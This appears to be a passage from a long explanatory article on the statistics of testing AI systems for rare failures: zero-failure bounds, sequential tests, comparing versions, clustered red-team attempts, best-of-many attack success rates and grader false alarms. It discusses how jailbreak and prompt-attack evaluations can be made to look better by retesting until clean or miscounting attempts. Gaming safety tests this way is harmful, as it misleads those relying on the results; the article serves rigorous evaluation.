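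An agent that never fails passes after 332 attempts, slightly more than the 299 in the fixed plan. Each failure adds about 254 failure-free attempts to the requirement, so an agent can recover from an unlucky start. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes about 96% of the time and takes about 410 attempts on average. The fixed plan that allows two failures gives it a similar chance of passing (97%) but always takes 628 attempts. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes slightly less than 5% of the time, and testers usually detect it sooner, after about 220 attempts on average.

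The saving is only an average, and an unlucky test can run much longer. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) reports a simulation that used continuous measurements instead of failures. The SPRT took about 24 observations on average when one of the two hypotheses was true. When the truth lay halfway between them, the average was 42 and the longest run took 384. A modified test with similar error rates was capped at 79 observations, but it needed about three more on average when one of the hypotheses was true. A company with a fixed testing budget might prefer the capped test.

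The SPRT belongs to a wider group of "anytime-valid" methods. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, define a method as anytime-valid if the probability that it is ever wrong, at any look during the evaluation, stays within the stated level. They explain this with a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis under test. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20.

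The payment agent's score is a fortune of this kind. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, and if the rate is higher, the average is less than 1. An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20, no matter how often the testers check the score or why they stop.

Some anytime-valid methods are badly suited to rare failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how AI models work, divides the total permitted error, δ, among all possible sample sizes. After n observations, its interval extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the estimate, where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). With δ at 5%, an agent that never failed would need about 139,000 attempts to show a failure rate below 1%. A tighter formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination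 Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces this to about 32,000, still nearly a hundred times the 332 attempts the SPRT needs. Both formulas allow for the largest variance a pass-or-fail result can have, which occurs at a failure rate of 50%. Their intervals therefore shrink roughly as 1/√n, whereas the zero-failure bound shrinks roughly as 1/n.

### Retesting until the result is clean

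Unplanned retesting discards failures that sequential methods would keep in the count. If the payment agent's true failure rate is 1%, a batch of 300 attempts has a 4.9% chance of containing no failures. A team that runs ten batches has about a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and if it reports only that batch, readers will see convincing evidence that the rate is below 1%. All ten batches together would contain about 30 failures in 3,000 attempts.

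The team might mislead readers unintentionally by blaming a failed batch on a faulty test environment and starting again, or by watching the results and stopping when they look good. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models and computed ordinary 95% intervals for their ranks at 200 points during the evaluation. Between 30% and 51% of the runs produced at least one false statement, whereas computing the intervals only once would have kept the error rate near 5%.

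The results of a retest are harder to judge when the developer has changed the system between tests. Developers should fix failures, but the earlier attempts then apply only to the old version, so the count of clean attempts has to start again.

After a fix, the test also has to start again with new prompts. Suppose an agent has 100 separate weaknesses, each of which causes a failure in one attack out of 10,000, so that it fails in 1% of attacks overall. A test of 300 attacks will find about three of the weaknesses. If the developer patches those three and reruns the same 300 attacks, the agent will pass every one, even though its true failure rate has only fallen from 1% to about 0.97%.

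*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), a paper on control policies trained in simulation, sets out conditions under which repeated testing of an updated system stays valid. The developer must freeze each new version before testing it and must never have trained it on the test data. Each test also gets its own share of the total permitted error. For the payment agent, the company could allow a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing the first version, 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third and so on, for a total of at most 5% however many versions it tests. With a limit of 1% on the failure rate, the first three versions would need 368, 437 and 505 clean attempts respectively. Each new version needs only about 69 more than the last.

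*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) applies stricter significance levels to "skills", packages that developers submit to extend what an agent can do. Testing four versions at the usual 5% level and keeping any that pass would raise the chance of admitting a useless one to about 19%. In one simulated history under the stricter levels, a helpful first version passed at a level of 0.022, and two useless edits then failed at levels of 0.0010 and 0.00046.

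### Self-driving cars and the limits of test driving

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, examined software that controls equipment such as aircraft. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), this work showed that some systems need to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could establish it alone. Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, for instance, requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

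*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the same argument to public policy on self-driving cars. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the 3.0/p0 formula, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

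Their other fatality estimates are far higher because they allow for the fatal crashes that real fleets have. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Less severe events require far fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety before release through test driving alone.

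When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the successor to that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Even with only three events, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99% if we treat the human rate as known. A difference this large can be detected in a few hundred million miles, whereas Kalra and Paddock's billions of miles were needed to detect a 20% improvement in deaths. An independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

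Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities, so it counts them together with serious injuries instead. Its total is close to the required 275 million miles, but that requirement applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

Waymo also pools the miles of many software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. Its record therefore describes an average of past versions, and a new release could be better or worse. Waymo decides whether each release is ready using a separate safety case, an argument built from several kinds of test. Because the cars drove these miles in a public service, the record supports Kalra and Paddock's view that this evidence is available only after deployment. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues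 (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

### Can prior evidence reduce the testing?

The 275-million-mile calculation does not use what engineers knew about the car before it drove. Zhao and colleagues object that a car may have simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings it to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bayesian inference can use such knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution over all possible failure rates. Nobody has grounds for specifying that much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

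Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on the rate. Many prior distributions fit those statements. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim after the test, so unstated assumptions can't raise that confidence.

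For a test with no failures, the worst case is easy to work out. It places probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above the limit p0, where a dangerous system is hardest to expose. Reaching a 95% probability that the rate is within the limit then takes about

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p0 − ε)

attempts, where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. Take Kalra and Paddock's fatality rate as the limit and a goal 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the original 275 million. At 50% confidence the requirement is 273 million, so the prior evidence saves almost nothing. At 10% it rises to 476 million.

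The method is much less favourable once a failure occurs. The worst-case prior can then place θ at the floor, where a failure would be almost impossible, so a single death counts heavily against the belief that the car met its goal. With Zhao and colleagues' example floor of one death in 10^15 miles, the assessor who began with 90% confidence needs about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with 435 million under the ordinary calculation. Strong prior evidence is therefore most useful for systems that go on to have no failures.

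Under the same formula, the company could approve its payment agent after 76 attacks without a failure, instead of 299, if it were 90% confident beforehand that the failure rate was no higher than 0.01%. A payment system that rejects any account missing from an approved list might justify that confidence, because engineers can inspect and test the list without understanding the language model. Confidence based only on the model's good behaviour in earlier tests would be harder to defend, particularly if those tests used similar attacks.

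## How many attempts does it take to show that one system fails less than another?

Suppose the vendor of the payment agent releases a new version and claims that it fails half as often under attack, in 0.5% of attempts instead of 1%. To check this by comparing failure counts, testers will need about 3,700 attempts on each version.

Showing that one system's failure rate is below a fixed limit takes far fewer attempts than comparing two systems. If the limit is 1%, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% has an 82% chance of passing a test of 1,941 attempts. In a comparison, the 1% is the old version's failure rate, which the testers also have to estimate, so chance affects both sides. The total rises to about 7,400 attempts, nearly four times as many.

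### The sample-size formula

If the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts needed on each system is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first term, z_α, is the number of standard errors the observed difference must exceed to count as significant. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The second, z_β, is the number of standard errors added to give the test its power, and is 0.842 for 80% power. The square of their sum is 6.18. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the expression in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is 3,679.

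A two-sided test, which could also detect that the new version is worse, needs 4,670 attempts on each version. Raising the one-sided test's power from 80% to 95% takes about 6,440 attempts on each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports a similar increase for comparing AI agents' success rates, where detecting a 2% improvement takes nine runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%.

In 3,679 attempts on each version, the old one fails about 37 times and the new one about 18 times. Detecting a halving always takes roughly these numbers of failures, so the number of attempts needed grows in proportion as failures become rarer. If the old version's failure rate is 0.1%, each version needs about 37,000 attempts, and if it is 0.01%, each needs about 370,000.

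The eight suites in Kaur's audit are too small to reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. In 8,000 simulated comparisons per suite, power was 22.6% for AdvBench, 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, and 59.3% for the largest suite. Half of the suites have adequate power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

### Six failures to none

This formula relies on the normal approximation, so testers need an exact calculation when there are few failures. The calculation is simple when they attack both versions equally often. If the two versions have the same low failure rate, each failure is then equally likely to come from either one, like a coin toss.

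Suppose the old version fails five times and the new one never does, over the same number of attempts. If both versions had the same failure rate, the probability that all five failures would come from the old one is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. A two-sided test doubles this, because five failures from the new version and none from the old would be equally unlikely. The p-value is therefore 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Six failures to none gives 2 × (1/2)^6, or 0.031, which is below it. With a one-sided test, five to none is enough, provided that the testers chose the direction beforehand.

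Six failures to none is equally strong evidence of a difference after 1,000 attempts on each version or after 100,000. If the safer version also fails, the other must fail more often still:

| Failures of the safer version | Failures of the other version needed | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |

Even if the new version never fails, the old one must fail at least six times for a two-sided test to show a difference. If testers make just enough attempts to expect six failures, they have only a 55% chance of seeing at least six. For an 80% chance, they need enough attempts to expect about 7.9 failures.

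| Old version's failure rate | Attempts on each version to expect six failures | Attempts on each version for an 80% chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 790 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 7,900 |
| 0.01% | 60,000 | 79,000 |

Published comparisons can be far from this minimum. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tested several models 240 times each on the same prompt about a former client's credentials. One model never gave the response being counted, and another gave it twice (0.8%). The difference between them had a p-value of 0.499, and with only two events in total, no split between the two models could have been significant. A third model gave the response in 28.8% of attempts, and the same test easily distinguished it from the other two.

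The normal approximation would make it too easy to declare a difference. If the old version fails four times in 1,000 attempts and the new one never does, the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.79 percentage points, which excludes zero even though the exact p-value is 0.125. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that, in small tests, this kind of interval contains the true difference much less often than it should. They prefer a Bayesian comparison, which gives the probability that one system is worse than the other. If the old version instead failed five times and the new one never did, their uniform priors would give a probability of about 98% that the old version has the higher failure rate.

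### Running both systems on the same prompts

Testers can often compare two systems more precisely by giving both the same prompts, which is called pairing. Some prompts are harder to resist than others, and pairing prevents one system from looking worse only because it received more of the hard ones.

The standard test for paired results, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the prompts on which exactly one of the two versions fails. If the versions have the same failure rate, each of these disagreements is equally likely to go either way. The exact p-value therefore comes from the same coin-toss calculation, applied to disagreements instead of failures. A split of six to none is significant, but five to none is not.

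In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) argue that the exact version is too conservative and favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. This lowers the p-value for a split of five to none from 0.0625 to 0.031. Either version is defensible, but testers who choose between them after seeing such a split can pick the result they want.

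Pairing can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed when the systems behave alike and the outcome is common. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to check whether cheaper ways of running a language model reduce its accuracy. In their example, two versions each answer about half the questions correctly but disagree on only 10%. Testing both on the same questions then cuts the variance of the difference to a fifth of what it would be with separate sets of questions.

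In one experiment by Kübler and colleagues, a version of a model that stored some of its working values less precisely scored 0.29 percentage points lower than the original on 20,282 questions. The paired standard error was 0.14 points, whereas an unpaired calculation would have given about 0.49. The p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ran three tests on each version and flagged a decline if any was significant, without correcting for the number of tests.

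When failures are rare, the number of prompts that pairing saves depends on how often both systems fail on the same prompt. The paired variance is approximately p₁ + p₂ − 2s, where s is the share of prompts on which both fail. If the payment agent's two versions fail independently, at rates of 1% and 0.5%, they will both fail on only one prompt in 20,000. Pairing then saves almost no prompts, and the testers still need nearly 3,700. If the old version also fails on half of the prompts that make the new one fail, they need about 2,470. If it fails on all of them, they need about 1,230.

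Pairing, or testing both versions on the same prompts, helps most when failures come from a specific weakness that both versions share. It helps little when each version fails at random, because two rare failures will seldom occur on the same prompt. Even then, testers lose almost nothing by pairing, unless they analyse the results as if the versions had been given different prompts.

The same model can produce a different number of harmful responses when a test is repeated. *SafeStart* (2026) used 472 harmful requests and the exact McNemar test to study whether a way of reducing models' running costs weakens their refusals. The researchers also reran each unmodified model four times with the requests in a different order. The share of harmful responses changed by as much as 2.75 percentage points, or about 13 requests, because small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations can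 change what a model writes. McNemar's test allows for such changes as long as they are equally likely in both directions. A reader who sees only two percentages can't tell these changes from a real effect.

### "No difference was found" and "the difference is small"

Suppose each version of the payment agent fails three times in 1,000 attempts. No test will find a difference, but a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one runs from about 0.18 to 5.5, so the new version could still fail more than five times as often.

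Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call it one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature to read a non-significant result as "no difference". Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, 59 of them claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant.

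To show that a difference is small, researchers first have to state the largest difference they would count as small, called the margin. In an equivalence test, they set this margin in advance and then try to reject two hypotheses: that the first system is worse by at least the margin, and that the second system is. If they reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

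Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that a study can also find both a difference and equivalence, when a very large sample reveals a gap too small to matter. If it finds neither, the result is undetermined, as with the three failures on each side.

A company replacing its payment agent probably doesn't mind if the new version is better, so it can use a non-inferiority test, which tries to rule out only that the new version is worse by a chosen margin or more. If the two versions have equal failure rates, the testers need about 55 failures in total to have 80% power to show that the new rate is less than twice the old one. That means roughly 2,750 attempts on each version if both fail 1% of the time, or 27,500 if both fail 0.1%.

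The margin has to suit the rarity of the failure. A margin of two percentage points may be reasonable for accuracy on an exam. But if the old agent fails in 0.1% of attempts, a new one that fails in 2% would fall within that margin despite failing 20 times as often. Expressing the margin as a ratio avoids this problem, and regulators already do so for generic drugs. Tomek and colleagues cite the rule that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic drug's measurements to the original's must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

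### An audit of claims that compressed models match the originals

Developers often compress a language model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and then describe the loss of quality as "negligible". In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) checked what evidence accompanies such claims. The audit covered all 17 claims that met fixed criteria, of which seven came from papers on compression methods, seven from official model cards or blogs, and three from vendors' documentation. Singh froze the protocol and the list of claims before computing any verdicts, and later excluded one claim because the recorded quotation did not appear in its source.

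None of the remaining 16 sources stated a margin in advance. Ten claimed equivalence only in words, and six gave a number calculated from the results. None released the answers to individual questions for the tasks its claim covered, although three did for other tasks. Without those answers, nobody outside the developer can run a paired test.

Singh could not assess five of the 16 claims numerically, mostly because the source omitted essential information, such as the number of questions. For the other 11, Singh calculated how many questions an equivalence test would need with a margin of two percentage points. Only the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ used too few questions, 1,838 instead of the required 2,010. Even that result depends on how often the compressed and original models disagree, which no source reported, so Singh estimated it from other models.

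However, the sample sizes Singh requires are too small for the stated power of 80%. An equivalence test succeeds only if both of its parts do, and Lakens's formula accounts for this, but Singh's doesn't. At those sizes, two identical models would pass only about 60% of the time. Correcting this raises every requirement by about 39%, to roughly 2,780 questions for GPTQ, and some of the ten claims that passed the audit might then fail. Singh's numbers are right for a non-inferiority test, which is arguably the better test for compression, since few users would object to an improvement.

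As Singh stresses, the audit doesn't show that any of the claims is false. Its 16 sources are also too few to describe the whole field. Its clearest finding, that margins and data are missing, doesn't depend on the power calculation.

Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. About 71% were undetermined, meaning the test could neither detect a difference nor establish equivalence within two points. In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Similarly, two versions of the payment agent could fail at the same rate but have different weaknesses, so a defence built around the old version's failures might not protect the new one.

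Testing more questions doesn't remove every source of random variation. In a separate experiment, Singh compressed four models with GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, using five different samples of calibration text for each. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the sample changed which method came out ahead. To claim that one training or compression method produces fewer failures than another, a developer therefore needs several models made with each method, as well as many attempts on each model.

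### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

Low power also exaggerates the differences that a test finds significant. Suppose testers make 520 attempts on each version of the payment agent, whose true failure rates are 1% and 0.5%. On average, the old version fails 5.2 times and the new one 2.6 times, a difference of 2.6. But the smallest difference that can be significant in the exact two-sided test is six, with six failures in one version and none in the other. Any significant result in favour of the new version therefore shows a fall of at least 1.15 percentage points, more than twice the true fall of 0.5.

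Only about 7% of such tests will find a significant improvement, and those that do will exaggerate it threefold on average. This exaggeration, called the winner's curse, can occur even when the testers do nothing wrong. Their estimates are right on average across all tests, but the significant ones are those in which chance made the difference look large.

van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated the size of this effect from 23,747 medical trials. The median trial had a power of only 13% to detect the treatment's actual effect, and at that power a significant result exaggerates the effect 2.9 times on average. At a power of 85%, the exaggeration is only 9%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found the same pattern in comparisons of language models, with more exaggeration when test sets were smaller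 or the models more nearly equal.

An exaggerated result can also make the next study too small. If the testers happen to see eight failures in 520 attempts on the old version and one in 520 on the new, they will estimate that the failure rate fell from 1.5% to 0.2%. The sample-size formula then suggests that about 580 attempts on each version would be enough to confirm the improvement. At the true rates, a test of that size has a power of only about 26%, so it will probably find nothing significant, and the company may conclude that the new version was never safer. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same sequence in drug research, where a promising first trial leads to a second one that is too small.

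A confidence interval shows how small the improvement could be, but it doesn't fully correct the bias from publishing only significant results. When power is below 50%, the intervals around significant results contain the true value less often than their confidence level implies, according to *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020). Developers can avoid this selection by publishing every comparison they make, significant or not.

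## What counts as one attempt, and what counts as one failure?

Every interval and sample-size formula uses two counts, the attempts and the failures, and both depend on the testers' choices. Testers might count a message, a prompt or a whole conversation as one attempt, and they need a grader to decide which attempts failed. A poor choice can change the reported failure rate by a factor of ten or more, and making more attempts doesn't correct the error.

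### Attempts that resemble one another

Suppose the payment agent resists all 1,000 attacks that testers made by wording each of 40 templates in 25 ways. These attempts aren't independent, so they carry less information than 1,000 unrelated attacks would.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts in each family of similar attacks, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two attempts in the same family. ρ is 0 if belonging to the same family makes no difference and 1 if all the attempts in a family end the same way. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent attempts that would provide as much information.

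Kaur shows that even a small correlation within families can greatly reduce the effective sample size. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of ten and 3.4 for families of 25. For families of 25, the effective sample size is about 0.29n, or 294 for the payment agent's 1,000 attempts.

Kaur advises against computing an exact interval from the effective sample size, which is 294 here. Putting 294 into the zero-failure formula would raise the upper bound from 0.30% to 1.01%, just above the company's limit. This use of the formula is unsound because the design effect describes how much clustering increases the variance of an estimated rate, while an exact interval depends on the probability of each count in a whole number of independent attempts. The problem is more obvious if the agent fails three times. Dividing three failures by 294 would more than triple the estimated rate,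 and scaling the failures down to match would leave 0.88 of a failure.

The beta-binomial model handles the clustering directly. It draws each family's failure rate from a beta distribution with mean p, and the spread of that distribution sets the correlation. With ρ at 0.1, the probability that a family of 25 contains no failures is

(1 − 9p/9) × (1 − 9p/10) × (1 − 9p/11) × … × (1 − 9p/33)

where the 9 in each numerator is 1/ρ − 1. Raising this product to the 40th power gives the probability that all 40 families are free of failures, which falls to 5% when p is 0.61%. The agent therefore meets the limit after all. At that rate, a family with any failures has about two on average, so a clean result from the 1,000 attempts is worth about as much as one from 500 independent attempts.

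The accuracy of the bound depends on the value used for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures because every family gives the same result. Kaur's reporting template lets testers state an upper limit on ρ instead. In the worst case, where ρ is 1, each family counts as one attempt, so the 40 families give an upper bound of 7.2% on the failure rate. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by writing new templates, but not by adding wordings of existing ones.

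Even a tiny correlation between attempts can matter when many come from the same person. Participants in Gray Swan's November competition made an average of about 1,260 attempts each. If they all made the same number, a correlation of 0.01 between attempts by the same person would reduce the effective sample size from 5.7 million to about 420,000.

### Prompts, responses and campaigns

Testers also create families when they run the same prompt several times. In the Claude 2 test, the count of four in 328 refers to prompts, each sampled five times, so the exact rate per response can't be calculated from it. Kaur notes that, according to the model card, about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the flagged cases. If this means two or three of the five, the four prompts produced between five and 18 harmful responses, a rate of 0.30% to 1.1% per response. We can't narrow that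 range from the published counts, because they don't show how often responses to the same prompt failed together.

The rate per prompt is also hard to interpret without the number of responses sampled per prompt. If a prompt draws a harmful response half the time, the chance of seeing at least one is 50% with a single response and 97% with five. A developer who sampled more responses per prompt would therefore report a higher failure rate per prompt for the same model.

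An adaptive campaign, in which each message depends on the last reply, counts as one attempt however many messages it contains. According to Kaur, a second attempt requires a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

Suppose ten experts each send the payment agent 100 messages and none succeeds. Counting the messages as 1,000 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that a message succeeds. Counting each expert's messages as one campaign gives no successes in ten, and an upper bound of 26% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. A company that expects persistent attackers needs the bound for campaigns. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these methods in their own favour by counting messages as attempts.

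### Best of many attempts

Red-team reports often summarise their results as an attack success rate. Despite the name, this is usually the share of goals that the testers achieved in however many tries they allowed, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal might be getting the model to comply with a particular request.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, gives two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared ("conceptual coherence"), and must measure them accurately ("measurement validity"). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

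Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison where a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The testers collected 392 responses to each request for the new method and graded the most promising one, but collected only one response per request for the established method. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

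Readers can't convert a single-attempt rate into a best-of-many rate unless they know how the failures are distributed across prompts. Two payment agents could each fail in 1% of single attempts. One has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the prompt. The other always fails on one prompt in 100 and never fails on the rest. If attackers try each prompt 50 times, they will succeed at least once on 39% of prompts against the first agent, but on only 1% against the second.

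Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under 49 different model settings. Under most settings, about 20% of single responses were failures. The best-of-49 rate, the share of prompts with at least one failure in 49 responses, varied much more because some settings gave a small chance of failure to prompts that had almost none under other settings.

They also tested the effect of retries alone by sending 160 unaltered requests from a large comparison of attack methods to a model 50 times each. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The original comparison had reported success rates of 31% for the unaltered requests, with one response each, and 88% for the most successful attack method, with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but retries could explain most of that method's apparent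 advantage over the unaltered requests.

Many of the reviewed papers did not clearly define their success rates. Publishing the number of responses and failures for each prompt would largely solve this, because readers could calculate the single-response rate and estimate the best-of-many rate for any number of tries up to the number sampled.

### These prompts, or prompts like them

Testers also have to decide which prompts a failure rate describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test.

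Suppose testers run 20 attacks on the payment agent 50 times each and it never fails. They can be 95% confident that its average failure rate on those 20 attacks is below 0.3%. But they have sampled only 20 of the attacks they could have written. If each attack either always works or never does, then at the same confidence level, up to 14% of similar attacks could always work.

For N prompts with K responses each, the variance of the average score, as an estimate of performance on similar prompts, is

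σ_B²/N + σ_W²/(NK)

where σ_B² is the variance between prompts and σ_W² is the variance between responses to the same prompt. Running each prompt more often reduces only the second term. If the testers care only about the prompts in the test, the first term drops out.

The usual standard error treats the questions in a test as a random sample. Its confidence intervals are therefore valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on similar questions) but unnecessarily wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test's own questions). Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, which announced these findings.

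Keller and colleagues also analysed results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this method gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but its intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower.

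The method can also show where inconsistency comes from. Some of the models averaged about 83% on both a data-table task and a logical-fallacy task. They answered individual table questions more consistently than individual fallacy questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. NIST also found that the human-written difficulty labels in GPQA-Diamond only weakly matched how difficult the questions were for the models. Testers may be similarly poor at guessing which attacks will work.

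When failures are rare, they give little information about how much prompts vary, so a mixed model's result can depend largely on the assumption that prompt effects are normally distributed. If no AI model fails, the data can't show how prompts differ.

Even generalized accuracy covers only prompts similar to those in the test. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a benchmark were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks misrepresent real attacks. But a test with no failures can put an upper bound on the failure rate in deployment only if there is some reason to think the agent will behave similarly on the prompts it receives in deployment.

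### When most reported failures are false alarms

The test prompts also have to match the definition of failure. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Ten of them were about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. A model that answered all ten would have a reported failure rate of 100% on them, even though nine of the answers would be borderline or allowed.

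Graders make mistakes even when failure is clearly defined. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless results it leaves unflagged. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 attempts and its grader has perfect sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. A million attempts will produce about 100 real failures, and the grader will flag them all. It will also flag 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless results, which is about 1,000 false alarms, or ten for every real failure.

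The same grader would be excellent for common failures:

| True failure rate | Rate the grader reports | False alarms per real failure | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.09% | 0.009 | 99% |
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 10 | 9% |

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why false alarms distort the measured rate much more than missed cases do when violations are rare. A grader that misses a tenth of violations lowers the measured rate by a tenth, whatever the true rate is. False alarms add a nearly constant amount, so their relative effect is roughly the false-alarm rate divided by the true rate, which grows without limit as the true rate approaches zero.

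Best-of-many scoring makes the problem worse because it gives the grader more chances to raise a false alarm. If its mistakes are independent, a grader with 99.9% specificity has a 32% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless responses, so a perfectly safe model could appear to fail on about a third of prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, in adversarial tests, language models used as graders were on average only slightly better than chance and substantially overestimated attack success compared with human checks. False alarms disproportionately raised the measured success of a popular best-of-many attack.

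### Correcting the count

Testers who know a grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can correct for its average error. The expected share of attempts that it flags, f, is

f = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders. In the example, f is 0.0011 and Sp is 0.999, so the numerator is 0.0001 and the formula recovers the true rate of one in 10,000.

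The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, the flagged rate of 0.11% and the false-alarm rate of 0.10%. If the testers assume a specificity of 99.89% instead of 99.9%, the corrected failure rate falls to zero, and if they assume 99.91%, it doubles to one in 5,000.

To estimate the grader's specificity to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 384,000 harmless results. If they checked 384,000 random results for failures instead, they would find about 38 and could estimate the failure rate roughly three times as precisely, without using the grader.

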